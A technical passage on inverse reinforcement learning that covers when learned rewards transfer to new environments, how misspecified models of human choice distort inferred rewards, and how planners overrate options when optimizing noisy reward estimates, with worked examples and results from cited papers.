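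Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this closeness with angles. Each reward is a point in a space with one axis for each state-action pair. The reward changes that go unnoticed in one environment form a flat surface through the origin, and those for a second environment form another. Both surfaces contain the line of changes that add the same constant everywhere. In three dimensions, the surfaces are like the covers of a book with this line as the spine, and the angle between them is how far the book is open.

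With more dimensions, two surfaces have several angles between them, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one surface and a direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions at right angles to those already used. The first angle is always zero because both surfaces contain the constants. The second is zero exactly when the surfaces share another direction, which is when the rank condition fails. If the second angle is small but not zero, some change to the reward cannot be detected in one environment and can barely be detected in the other.

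A larger second angle also makes the estimated reward less sensitive to errors in the data. Suppose each environment's demonstrations leave an error of at most e in the part of the reward that they can reveal. Ignoring constants, the reward estimated from both environments is then within e/sin(θ/2) of the true reward, where θ is the second angle. This is 2e at 60 degrees and 57e at 2 degrees. The bound on the loss in a new environment grows with the square of 1/sin(θ/2), so it is about 800 times larger at 2 degrees than at 60.

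The bound's remaining constants are very large. One is the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1 − β), or about 17 million for four actions and β = 0.9. The bound is therefore more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting a loss. In a simulated grid, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour learned a reward from one demonstrator in a north wind and another in an east wind, then used it in a south wind. Stronger winds widened the second angle, and the learned reward transferred better.

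For a single source environment, the largest angle matters instead. If it is small, differences in reward that go unnoticed in the source also go nearly unnoticed in the target, so the reward transfers with little loss. It is therefore safe to transfer a reward between two similar environments, but observing the demonstrator in both is a poor way to learn a reward that transfers to other environments.

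### Choosing where to watch next

Changing the environment is usually easier than collecting another demonstration. A robotics laboratory can change the weight or friction of an object in minutes, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which of the available environments the demonstrator should work in next.

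Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It first visits each environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the weights, then uses this estimate to calculate how informative each environment is. An environment is informative about a change to the weights if the change would noticeably alter the demonstrator's behaviour there. If the behaviour would stay the same, no number of demonstrations there can reveal the change. For the driver, one trip during the major roadworks contains more than 500 times as much information about the undetermined gap d as one trip during the minor ones.

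The method compares what each environment offers with what the learner already has. Let v be a possible change to the weights, H_P the information that one round in environment P provides, and H the total from all rounds so far. The gain from P is

g(P) = the largest value of (vᵀH_P v)/(vᵀHv) over all changes v that some available environment can reveal

The next demonstration takes place in the environment P where g(P) is largest. After the warm-up, the loss from using the current reward in P is at most g(P) times a factor common to all environments, so this is the environment with the worst guarantee. In their experiments, Villin and colleagues used a variant that counts the information about every change, not only the change with the largest ratio.

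Their guarantee for a new environment P has two parts. Leaving out logarithms and constants, the loss is at most

d* · d_U / N + g⊥(P) · B²

In the first part, N is the total number of demonstrations, and d_U is the number of independent features of the reward that the available environments can together reveal. The factor d* is at least proportional to d_U and can be larger when outcomes are random. This part shrinks as N grows. It does not depend on the number of available environments, although having more of them lengthens the warm-up.

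In the second part, B is the largest possible size of the weights, and g⊥(P) measures how much behaviour in P depends on changes that none of the available environments can reveal. This part does not contain N, so if every available environment has dry roads, for example, more trips on them will not reveal how a driver weighs the risk of skidding. Only a new kind of environment, or an assumption about the reward, can reduce this part. It is zero for the available environments themselves.

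### A test in 1,000 new environments

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 20 states and five actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrations of 100 steps each. The methods that used several environments drew on a set of ten, all with certain outcomes for every action. The researchers then measured the loss in 1,000 new environments where outcomes were random. The table gives the largest loss across these 1,000 environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

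| Method | What it learned | Uniformly diverse training set | Arbitrarily diverse training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active selection without warm-up | A reward, from chosen environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection after warm-up | A reward, from chosen environments | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Round-robin | A reward, from all ten in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| RIME | One policy, from varied environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
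| Behavioural cloning | One policy, from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward learning | A reward, from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

The reward learned in one environment did slightly worse than the clone in both columns, even though the learner could replan with it in each of the 1,000 new environments. This is unsurprising because the demonstrations don't fully determine the reward. Cloning amounts to planning with log π as the reward, while the reward learner here sets whatever the demonstrations leave undetermined to zero. Both choices are arbitrary, so there is no particular reason to expect either to be right once the dynamics change.

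In the first column, spreading the same 100 demonstrations over ten environments in turn cut the reward learner's loss from 18.18 to 3.15, and choosing the environments actively reduced it only slightly more. Imitation also benefited from the variation. RIME, which Jongseong Chae and others proposed in 2022, learns a single policy by imitating demonstrators in several environments. Its score of 4.91 closes about 83 per cent of the gap between the clone and the best method, without any planning in the new environment.

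Variation alone helped less in the second column. Round-robin was barely better than the clone, and RIME was worse. Active selection lowered the loss to 12.63, so the choice of environments for the demonstrations mattered a good deal. An earlier active method, by Thomas Kleine Buening and others, had a loss of 16.52. RIME may have done poorly because a single policy has to compromise when different environments require different actions, but the experiment does not test that explanation.

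In the first column's heading, "uniformly" diverse means that the environments in a set differ by similar amounts, and those amounts were small. The average second angle was 0.03 radians, or about 2 degrees, against 0.57 radians in the "arbitrarily" diverse sets. The lower losses in the first column are therefore no evidence that more diversity helps. They aren't good evidence against it either, because even the clone, which was trained in only one environment, did better there.

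The results would be more informative with another baseline, a clone that takes a description of the dynamics as input. At the fork, such a clone matched the learned reward once the data contained two values of p. In this test, RIME and the ordinary clone had to use the same policy in all 1,000 environments, while the reward learners knew each environment's dynamics and planned for them. Some of the remaining gap may come from that knowledge rather than from having learned a reward.

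Active selection also did better without a warm-up than with one, although the guarantee covers only the version with a warm-up. The same happened in a second test with 100 small mazes, where selection without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match round-robin's results with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In an open maze with no reachable goal, the demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that no reachable cell is worth more than another.

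All of these problems are small enough to list every state. The demonstrators were simulated and exactly soft-optimal, and the learner knew how random their choices were. Villin and colleagues show that departures from this model add a further loss that more data cannot remove. They also let the reward take any value for each state and action, the hardest case for learning from one environment. A justified restriction, such as a reward that depends only on the state, could have narrowed the gap.

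A simulated demonstrator adapts to new dynamics at once, but a human driver may need weeks to learn how bad the roadworks are. Trips from those weeks reflect the driver's old beliefs, and an analyst who assumes that the driver knew the new odds will misread them. Rolland and colleagues suggest using one demonstrator whose environment changes over time, which is common in economics, but the analyst would then need to know when the demonstrator had learned the new dynamics.

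### Estimating the reward and the new plan together

Even when the data determine the reward, the estimate will contain errors. The usual procedure estimates the reward from the source environment and then treats that estimate as exact when planning for the target, so the errors carry over into the plan. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solve both problems at once.

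For example, suppose the analyst computes the source reward from a quantity q that satisfies q = 1 + 0.9q. The correct value is 10, but the fitting procedure stops early at 9. The two-step method carries this error of 1 into the target plan, but the analyst can use the equation to correct it. Substituting 9 into the right-hand side gives 9.1, which is 0.1 more than 9, and dividing this difference by 1 − 0.9 gives exactly the missing 1.

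In the full problem, q has a value for each state and action, and the equation describes how values accumulate under the source dynamics. Solving the source and target equations together in effect adds this correction to the target equation. The direct effect of the error on the target plan then cancels to first order, leaving only smaller terms.

The correction cannot fix errors in the equation itself. If an error in the estimated source dynamics turns the 0.9 into 0.91, the corrected answer is 11.1 instead of 10. The joint method also needs an anchor, because it does not resolve the ambiguity in the reward. If the anchor is wrong, the method will estimate the wrong reward more accurately. Hao and colleagues also point out that the joint method solves a larger estimation problem and may not perform better in every sample.

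They tested it on a simulator of patients with sepsis, which has 128 states and eight treatment combinations. The target differed from the source in its dynamics, its discount factor and how much randomness the policy should have. The anchor was giving no treatment. The table shows results with 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes, for two settings of the target's σ.

| | Two-step method | Joint method |
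|---|---|---|
| Squared error in state values, σ = 0.05 | 83.38 | 6.739 |
| Regret, σ = 0.05 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| Squared error in state values, σ = 0.2 | 72.77 | 6.327 |
| Regret, σ = 0.2 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 |

The error in the estimated values fell by more than 90 per cent, but regret fell by only 2 to 4 per cent. A policy depends on how the values of the actions in a state compare, so a large error shared by all of them can do little harm. For a hospital that only wants treatment recommendations, the joint method made almost no difference here. It would matter much more to an economist estimating how much better off patients would be under the new conditions. The gains at the lower setting of σ were largest when source demonstrations were scarce.

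### Holding out whole environments

Researchers usually test a learned model on trips held out of training. If those trips come from the same environments as the training data, the test provides little evidence about transfer. Every reward that fits the source behaviour predicts new source trips equally well, including log π, which is the cloned policy written as a reward. Testing on a later week of traffic on the same roads has this weakness.

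To test transfer, researchers have to set aside every trip from some environments. They should do this before tuning anything, because held-out environments that were used to choose a setting are no longer a fair test of it. If there are only a few environments, they can hold out each one in turn and train on the rest. Andrews and colleagues similarly tested economic models on whole groups of subjects that were not used to fit the models.

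The held-out environments should differ from the training environments in the same way the target environment will. Villin and colleagues trained in environments where the outcomes of actions were certain and tested in ones where they were uncertain. For a city planning to close a bridge, the closest match to the target is an earlier closure, and the comparison should include a behavioral clone that takes travel times as inputs. Researchers can measure regret directly in a simulation, but they don't know the true reward when the demonstrators are people, so they have to compare predicted choices with actual ones in the held-out environment.

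The sample size in such a test is the number of environments. A million trips from ten held-out cities give only ten chances to see a transfer fail. If those ten are a random sample of the places where someone will use the reward, and transfer succeeds in all of them, the true failure rate could be as high as 26 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent takes 59 environments without a failure.

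Rolland and colleagues' second test helps to interpret the result. If it shows that the training environments determine behaviour in the held-out one, then with enough data, a bad forecast there points to a false assumption, such as that the reward stayed the same or that the demonstrator follows the softmax rule. If they do not, the forecast also depends on how the learning method filled in the undetermined part of the reward. A good forecast is then evidence that the method filled it in well for that environment, and a bad one may mean only that the training set needs another environment.

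## Choosing a model of the demonstrator, and what a wrong one costs

A forecast can fail in a held-out environment because the demonstrator does not follow the softmax rule. We have assumed that rule in the calculations so far, and usually the demonstrator's discount factor and knowledge of the dynamics too. An analyst needs some assumption of this kind, because choices are evidence about a reward only if we know how the demonstrator gets from a reward to a choice. For example, if a driver sits in the same jam every morning, we can infer that the alternative road is even worse only if the driver knows about that road.

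Reward learning, unlike imitation, needs a model of how the demonstrator makes choices, and it is misspecified when that model is wrong. Some misspecification is unavoidable with people. Skalse and Abate note that researchers can detect differences between human data and data simulated with the standard models of choice.

### An impatient person and a patient analyst

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between a prize worth 1 now and a prize worth 4 that arrives after three steps. The person discounts by a factor of 0.5 per step, so the later prize is worth 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5 at the moment of choice. With σ = 1, the log-odds of taking the immediate prize are 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the person takes it 62 per cent of the time.

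An analyst knows that the immediate prize is worth 1, assumes a discount factor of 0.9, and wants to find the value v of the later prize. The observed 62 per cent requires 0.9³ × v = 0.5, so v = 0.69. The model fits perfectly, and more data of the same kind would never reveal the mistake.

If the delay is removed and both prizes are available at once, the best choice yields 4. The clone still takes the smaller prize 62 per cent of the time and averages 2.13. A machine that maximizes the inferred reward values the smaller prize at 1 and the larger at 0.69, so it takes the smaller one every time and gets 1. The misspecified structural estimate therefore does worse than imitation, even though this is the kind of change that is supposed to favour structure. This holds whether or not the person's impatience was a mistake, because both patient and impatient people prefer 4 to 1 when there is no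 wait.

The table shows what happens under other assumed discount factors. All of them fit the original choices perfectly.

| Assumed discount factor | Inferred value of the later prize | Forecast share taking the smaller prize, no delay | What a maximizing machine gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 4.00 | 5% | 4 |
| 0.6 | 2.31 | 21% | 4 |
| 0.7 | 1.46 | 39% | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 51% | 1 |
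| 0.9 | 0.69 | 58% | 1 |

The forecast gets steadily worse as the assumed factor moves away from the truth, but the machine's result does not change until that factor passes 0.79, where the inferred values of the two prizes cross. Even at 0.9, the structural forecast of 58 per cent is slightly closer to the true 5 per cent than the clone's 62, so an economist who only wanted a forecast would have done no worse with it than with the clone. The machine loses 3 units on every choice because it always picks the prize it infers to be better. If it chose by the softmax rule, it would earn an average of 2.27 units, a little more than the clone.

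### Every reward fits some way of choosing

If we drop the assumption about how the demonstrator chooses, we cannot learn both the reward and the way of choosing from behaviour alone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed this by describing a person with a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return the observed policy.

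The usual preference for the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits the behaviour contains enough information to compute the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. But some absurd explanations take only a few more lines of code than the policy, so they are among the simplest available. In one, the person wants nothing and acts out a fixed routine. In another, the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner maximizes only the immediate reward. The reward log π, which turns planning back into cloning, explains behaviour in much the same way.

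Reversing the sign of the reward causes a worse problem. If the correct reward is replaced with its negative, and the correct planner with one that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the two reversals cancel and the predicted behavior stays the same. A person who wants the larger prize and usually pursues it well behaves exactly like someone who hates prizes and is consistently bad at avoiding them. The second explanation is about as simple as the first, and a machine that adopted its reward would aim for the worst outcomes. Watching the person in more environments can settle the reward when the choice model is known, but it can't rule out the reversed pair, which matches the original in every environment.

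These results depend on a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most of us would accept is much more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence includes the anchoring effect, in which irrelevant numbers change what people will pay for goods. An acceptable explanation would have to specify how strong the effect is for each person and product, and people disagree about what counts as rational.

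The result shows that some judgement about what counts as a mistake has to come from outside the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call such judgements normative assumptions. People seem to share many of them, since we often agree about what other people want and where they go wrong. The result doesn't show that inferring rewards is hopeless, because nobody would seriously consider all possible planners.

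### Good predictions from a wrong reward

In their 2017 essay *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but a small error in how it represents the plan might bring its accuracy below 99 per cent. Choosing the more accurate model can therefore mean choosing the wrong reward. The mistake shows up if a shortcut to the goal opens, because the first model predicts that the person will carry on with the boring task.

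In the second example, a simulation, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and puts it off until the last day. After six days, a model that assumes softmax choice with ordinary discounting assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finishes it, the model's estimate of how much she cares returns almost to its starting value, because the model can fit the whole sequence only by treating her behaviour as very noisy. A model that also allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to the immediate present, never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

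Wrong assumptions about what the demonstrator knows can be just as misleading. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an analyst who assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they like walking.

A better choice model or a test in a new environment could expose all of these errors, but the error in Steinhardt and Evans's last example is harder to detect. Bob is a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment were available. A reward that values smoking predicts his behaviour correctly under many changes of circumstance, so it is good enough for an economist forecasting tobacco sales. But a machine that served Bob by offering him cigarettes would probably be making a mistake, and even perfect forecasts in every new environment would not show that the reward was right for acting on his behalf.

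### From small errors in the model to errors in the reward

No model of human choice is exact, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one result showing that it can and another showing that it may not.

A list of parameters θ describes the reward, and the analyst picks the θ that makes the recorded choices most likely under the assumed model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the error in the choice model. It is the average, over the demonstrator's choices, of the logarithm of the ratio of each choice's true probability to its probability under the assumed model. It is zero only when the two probabilities match for every choice.

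The negative result covers problems with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any assumed model, any set of recorded choices and any small ε, there is a possible demonstrator whose divergence from the model is below ε in every state and for every reward, but whose true reward is far from the estimate. In the theorem, the squared error exceeds half the largest possible squared distance between two rewards. The general bound should be a quarter, because an estimate in the middle of an interval is at most half the interval's length from any point in it, but the conclusion is the same.

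Hong and colleagues build this demonstrator by adding a narrow spike of probability to the assumed model at each recorded action, but only under one distant reward. The spikes are so narrow that they hardly change the divergence, but every recorded action lies on one, so an analyst who knew the true model of the demonstrator would choose the distant reward. They consider this demonstrator unlikely in practice. Its spikes have to coincide with the recorded actions, and it would rarely produce such data because almost all of its actions fall outside the spikes.

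The positive result requires strong log-concavity. As θ varies, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. Then

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the divergence at the true reward, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits.

Suppose the data are unlimited, and let d be the distance between the estimate and the true θ. Because of the curvature, the assumed model fits the choices worse at the true θ than at the estimate, by at least (c/2)d². This gap cannot exceed D, because the model at the true θ fits worse than the demonstrator's own probabilities by exactly D, and no model can fit better than those probabilities. So (c/2)d² ≤ D. Because the bound is linear in the squared error, halving the error may require cutting the divergence to a quarter.

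When c is small, behaviour barely responds to the reward, so even a minor modelling error can change the estimate a lot. In the delayed-prize example, if the later prize is worth between 0 and 4, c is about 0.06 for the analyst's model, and D is 0.67. The bound allows an error of up to 4.7, which is wider than the range itself, and the actual error is 3.3.

Hong and colleagues also bounded D for two common biases. If the demonstrator has false beliefs about the dynamics, D is at most 2AR/(1 − β)² times the largest error in the believed probabilities, where A is the number of actions and R the largest reward. If the demonstrator's discount factor is β* and the analyst assumes β, D is at most 2AR|β − β*|/((1 − β)(1 − β*)). Both bounds shrink in proportion to the bias, but they can be very loose. For the delayed prize, the second bound is 128, while the actual value of D is 0.67.

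Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary problems. It fails when an action becomes less attractive as θ rises and then more attractive again. In one of their examples, a three-by-three grid, going up from the centre is best if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

### Tests with simulated and human players

Hong and colleagues first tested the positive result on three small grids. An agent could head for a distant goal of unknown value or settle for a nearer reward of 1, with lava traps along the way and a 30 per cent chance of moving in the wrong direction. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated that chance, and others were too short-sighted. The analyst assumed that they had neither bias. As the biases grew, the divergence and the error in the goal's estimated value also grew, and the error did not jump suddenly at small divergences.

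They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's position. The simulated demonstrators either misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft or had not finished learning the game.

Ten people then played a version with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a clone on the pooled games and treated it as the true human policy. They gave the analyst a series of models that ranged from near-optimal play to the clone. The error in the inferred position of the pad shrank as the model got closer to the clone.

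These results are encouraging, but the tests were easy in some respects. Each had only one unknown number, and Hong and colleagues assumed throughout that the correct choice model would determine the reward uniquely. In the human test, the most accurate model was the clone that had generated the data, so the error was bound to be small for that model. The experiment shows that the error fell steadily as the models became more accurate.

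The bound also covers only the learned reward, not the performance of a machine that uses it. Hong and colleagues warn that some environments amplify small errors in the learned reward, so they could not bound the loss in performance without knowing the target environment. Suppose a machine must choose permanently between two routes whose true rewards are 1.00 and 1.05 per step, but it has learned them as 1.00 and 0.95. The error is only 0.1 on the second route, but it leads the machine to choose the first and lose 0.05 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5 units.

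### Why another analysis reached a darker conclusion

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because a very small reward and its negative are close by that measure but rank all policies in opposite orders. They instead use their 0-to-1 scale of how differently two rewards rank policies, where 0.5 means roughly no relation.

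They prove that if the analyst is even slightly wrong about the demonstrator's discount factor, or about the dynamics the demonstrator believes in, the error on this scale is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. They also show that for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the softmax rule, arbitrarily small changes in the observed policy can correspond to large changes in the reward.

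The proofs about the discount factor and the dynamics use rewards with very large hidden terms, like the entry bonus and exit penalty in the earlier three-state example. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of allowed rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided that the set still contains the true reward.

Most of the disagreement with Hong and colleagues comes from which rewards each analysis allows. Estimating three weights on time, tolls and distance is closer to Hong's setting, while training a network that can give any value to any state is closer to Skalse and Abate's. But the delayed-prize example had only one unknown number and no hidden terms, and its ranking still reversed, so a simple reward isn't a sufficient safeguard.

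A wrong σ does less damage. Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the error leaves the ranking of policies intact, since σ only sets the unit of reward. Villin and colleagues show that when a demonstrator's randomness differs from the assumed level, the resulting loss grows at most with the square of the mismatch, so a 10 per cent error causes little loss.

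The unit matters again when a delay measured in minutes is added. With the correct σ of 2 minutes, the commuter's bridge is worth 2 minutes more than the tunnel. An analyst who had only the choices and assumed a σ of 4 minutes would infer an advantage of 4 minutes. Both estimates rank the bridge first, but if roadworks add 3 minutes to it, the tunnel becomes the better route and the analyst would still rank the bridge first.

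### Irrational choices and unseen options

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared biases by changing one part of a rational planner's calculation at a time. Changing the discount factor gives short-sightedness, for example, and changing the believed dynamics gives optimism or an illusion of control. They simulated people with each bias in small random environments with 64 possible rewards, and measured how much probability an analyst would give to the true one. They used simulations partly because checking an inferred reward against a real person's true reward requires already having a correct account of that person's biases.

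Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematically biased person as noisily rational (roughly, as following the softmax rule) could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and leaving the probabilities of the rewards unchanged. But an analyst who knew the bias could often learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. In their driving example, a far-sighted driver behaves the same way whether or not they care about speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the wrong side if they want speed and stays in lane if they don't, so the analyst can tell which they prefer. Chan and colleagues also found that getting the type of bias right helped even when its strength was wrong.

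The analyst can also be wrong about which options the demonstrator was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they never noticed the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer a taste for flashy packaging and high prices.

In simulations by Freedman and colleagues on small grids with lava, giving the robot a wrong list of the person's options usually did no harm. The median regret, measured against a plan based on the correct list, was zero. When the robot's list included everything the person could do plus a better option that they lacked, as with the peanuts, the average regret was 0.23. It rose to 2.06 when the list included such an option but left out some of the person's real ones, because the person's choice could then be the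 worst item on the list. In one case, the person's only available routes were long and crossed lava, and they took the slightly better one. The robot's list contained that route and some shorter ones with less lava, so the robot inferred a reward that favoured long trips through lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot's list should err on the side of including too many options.

### Learning how the demonstrator chooses

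If a wrong assumption about biases does so much harm, it would be better to learn the biases from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with a neural network that learns to turn a map and a reward into a policy. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way on many similar tasks. They also assumed either that the analyst knows the reward on some of the tasks and can learn the biases there, or that the demonstrator is close to optimal, so that training can start from an optimal planner and adjust it.

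They simulated 12 demonstrators on random grids. One group of six had an optimal planner and five biased ones, and the other group had a noisy version of each. The table gives the reward a machine earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over each group.

| How the analyst modelled the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assumed optimal | 96 | 48 |
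| Network, assumed optimal | 87 | 47 |
| Network, assumed noisily rational | 75 | 85 |
| Network, learned on tasks with known rewards | 87 | 92 |
| Network, learned with the rewards, starting from optimal | 87 | 86 |
| Network, learned with the rewards, no starting point | 3 | 3 |

Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the demonstrator's biases is smaller than the harm from using a neural network that plans inaccurately. This was true for the demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner did best even though five of the six were biased. With noisy demonstrators, both learned models that made a further assumption did much better than the exact planner. Learning the biases was therefore safer than assuming optimal behaviour when the analyst didn't know which kind of demonstrator to expect.

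The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. This version had no known rewards and no optimal starting point, and its inferred rewards earned only 2.6 per cent of the maximum for every demonstrator. Yet when Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the true rewards the same, it predicted the demonstrators' actions better than any other version. For the optimal demonstrator, it was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the exact planner, whose inferred reward earned 98 per cent of the maximum. (Often several actions are equally good, which keeps accuracy low.) The identical 2.6 per cent scores suggest that the inferred rewards hardly depended on the demonstrations and that the network had learned to predict behaviour without using those rewards.

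Researchers can sometimes know a demonstrator's reward by assigning the goal. For example, they can ask drivers to reach an address as fast as possible and record their systematic mistakes. Applying these findings to other settings assumes that drivers make the same mistakes when they choose their own goals, which Shah and colleagues consider a strong assumption.

More recent work tries to learn about particular departures from the standard model. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with people who overlook part of a task while demonstrating it. The robot asks for extra demonstrations aimed at what they may have missed. The analysis then uses the same reward for all the demonstrations but, for each batch, a separate measure of how closely the person attended to each feature.

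Suppose a driver's dislike of tyre wear is worth 2 units, but the driver gives it only a tenth of its full weight unless someone asks about it. The log-odds of choosing the gentler road are then 0.2 on ordinary trips and 2 on trips when someone asks. Pooling equal numbers of both gives an estimate of about 0.9, less than half the true value. Modelling a separate attention level for each kind of trip would correct this, but only the product of attention and dislike can be estimated from the trips, so the levels must be set using other information. *Robots That Know What to Ask* tunes them on simulated human feedback, and they may not suit real people.

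*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops a different assumption, that the demonstrator's policy stays fixed. Its approach suits the driver who needs weeks to learn how bad the roadworks are.

### Signs of a wrong model

The clearest sign that the model is wrong is a choice that it rules out. If a person takes an option that wasn't on the robot's list, the list is wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot fall back on a safe default.

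A model that fits perfectly in one environment may also need a different reward to fit the next. If the larger prize comes after one step instead of three, the impatient person values it at 2 and takes the smaller prize 27 per cent of the time. An analyst who still assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers that the larger prize is worth 2.22, whereas the three-step delay implied 0.69. The prize hasn't changed, so the model must be wrong. Fitting the choices at both delays together gives the correct values, a discount factor of 0.5 and a prize worth 4.

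Estimates that swing as data arrive, as they did for Alice, are another sign of a wrong model, and so is a fit that depends on an implausible amount of noise. But none of these checks would detect the error in the reward that assigns value to Bob's smoking, because that reward keeps predicting what he does. To find that error, someone has to ask what Bob would want on reflection and decide how much weight to give his answer.

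When several models of choice remain plausible, the analyst can infer a reward under each and compare the resulting plans. For the delayed prize, every discount factor from 0.4 to 0.7 leads the machine to take the larger prize, so an analyst confident of that range doesn't need a more exact figure. If 0.9 is also plausible, the simplest remedy is to ask the person which prize they would take if both were available today.

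## Using a learned reward beyond the data

In the delayed-prize example, the reward estimated with a discount factor of 0.9 gave a slightly better forecast than the clone, but a machine that maximized it earned less than half as much. An economist who overestimates how much drivers like a road only gets a forecast wrong, while a planner with the same estimate sends cars down that road. A planner also picks the option with the highest estimate, so it tends to pick overrated options.

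Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, warn that an imprecise reward leads to poor policies as well as unreliable forecasts. They conclude that imitation is strictly easier than estimating a reward. Their reward estimation method has to fit the demonstrator's choices, as imitation does, but also satisfy the Bellman equation. The extra work is worthwhile only if planning with the estimated reward produces a better policy than copying the demonstrator, which depends on where the errors in the reward are.

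### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose ten routes are equally good, and the learned reward for each is its true reward plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The estimate for any one route is as likely to be too low as too high. But a planner takes the route with the highest estimate, which here is the route with the largest error. The largest error is about 1.5 on average with ten routes and about 3.2 with 1,000.

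An economist who searched thousands of tax schedules for the highest estimated welfare would have the same problem, but most studies compare only a few. A planner usually has far more options. A trip through ten junctions with two exits each has 1,024 possible routes. However, routes that share roads also share errors, which makes the overestimate smaller.

The overestimate does no harm in this example, because no other route would have been better. When the routes really differ, choosing by a noisy estimate still helps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for the case where true rewards and errors are independent and normally distributed. If the errors average zero, then

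expected true advantage = estimated advantage × Var(reward) / (Var(reward) + Var(error))

where both advantages are relative to the average option. If rewards and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, half of any apparent advantage is real. The best-looking of 1,000 routes then appears to be 4.6 units better than average and is really 2.3 units better. The best route is 3.2 units better than average, so the planner loses something to the noise but does much better than someone who picks at random.

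Under these conditions, a more thorough search always raises the expected true reward. Optimization does harm only if the errors are larger for bad options or favour them. Suppose 900 familiar routes are all worth 0, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1. Another 100 unfamiliar routes are all worth −1, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 0.3 among the familiar routes and about 1.5 among the unfamiliar ones. The planner will almost always choose an unfamiliar route and get a reward of −1 instead of 0, even though the errors average zero in both groups.

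### When the plan leaves the data

A short calculation shows how much the gap between familiar and unfamiliar options can matter. Let d_π(s,a) be the share of its discounted time that policy π spends on action a in state s. Since the discounted steps add up to 1 + β + β² + … = 1/(1 − β), the policy's return (the discounted sum of its rewards) is

J(π) = Σ d_π(s,a) r(s,a) / (1 − β)

Replacing r with the learned reward r̂ gives the estimated return. The gap between the two is therefore at most

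Σ d_π(s,a) |r̂(s,a) − r(s,a)| / (1 − β)

This is the average error in the reward over the places where the new policy goes. An analyst can at best know ε, the average error over the places that the data cover. Let C be the largest ratio between the new policy's share of time on any state and action and the data's share. Then d_π is at most C times the data's share everywhere, and

gap between estimated and true return ≤ Cε / (1 − β)

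Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, ε is 0.01 and β is 0.99, so the largest possible return is 100. If the new policy visits the same places in the same proportions as the data, C is 1 and the gap is at most 1. If C is 1,000, the bound is 1,000, which is useless because it exceeds any possible return.

The bound stops being useful at C = 100, and a loss that large is possible. If the learned reward is 1 and the true reward is 0 in a region that makes up 1 per cent of the data, and the two rewards agree everywhere else, the average error is still 0.01. A planner that finds that region and stays there has an estimated return of 100 and a true return of 0.

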